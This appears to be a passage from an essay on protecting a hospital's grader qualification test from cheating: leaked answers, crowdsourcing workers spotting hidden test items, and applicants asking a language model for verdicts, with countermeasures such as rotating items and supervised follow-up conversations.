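Test items lose their value once applicants know them. Suppose a grader who is right 75% of the time has learned the answers to 10 of the 40 items from a friend. Her chance of passing rises from 30% to 67%, and her score won't look unusual to the hospital.

Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers who cooperate can also identify hidden test items during the work, because a project has only a limited number of them. Workers who recognise the tests can answer those carefully and rush everything else. *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing* reports that the most common countermeasures are ineffective in practice.

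The hospital can make this harder by keeping a large pool of items, retiring each after a few uses and adding new ones regularly. It can also compare people's scores on old and new items of similar difficulty, since a grader who does much better on the old ones may have seen them before. Both measures require more settled verdicts, so the hospital has to keep adding to the answer key.

Applicants who take the test at home may also ask a language model for the verdicts. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* told candidates to use only their own knowledge, but candidates can ignore such an instruction. Asking for written reasons helps little, because a model can write those too. A supervised test, perhaps followed by a short conversation about two or three of the verdicts, makes it less likely that the hospital will pay a doctor's wages for a model's opinion.
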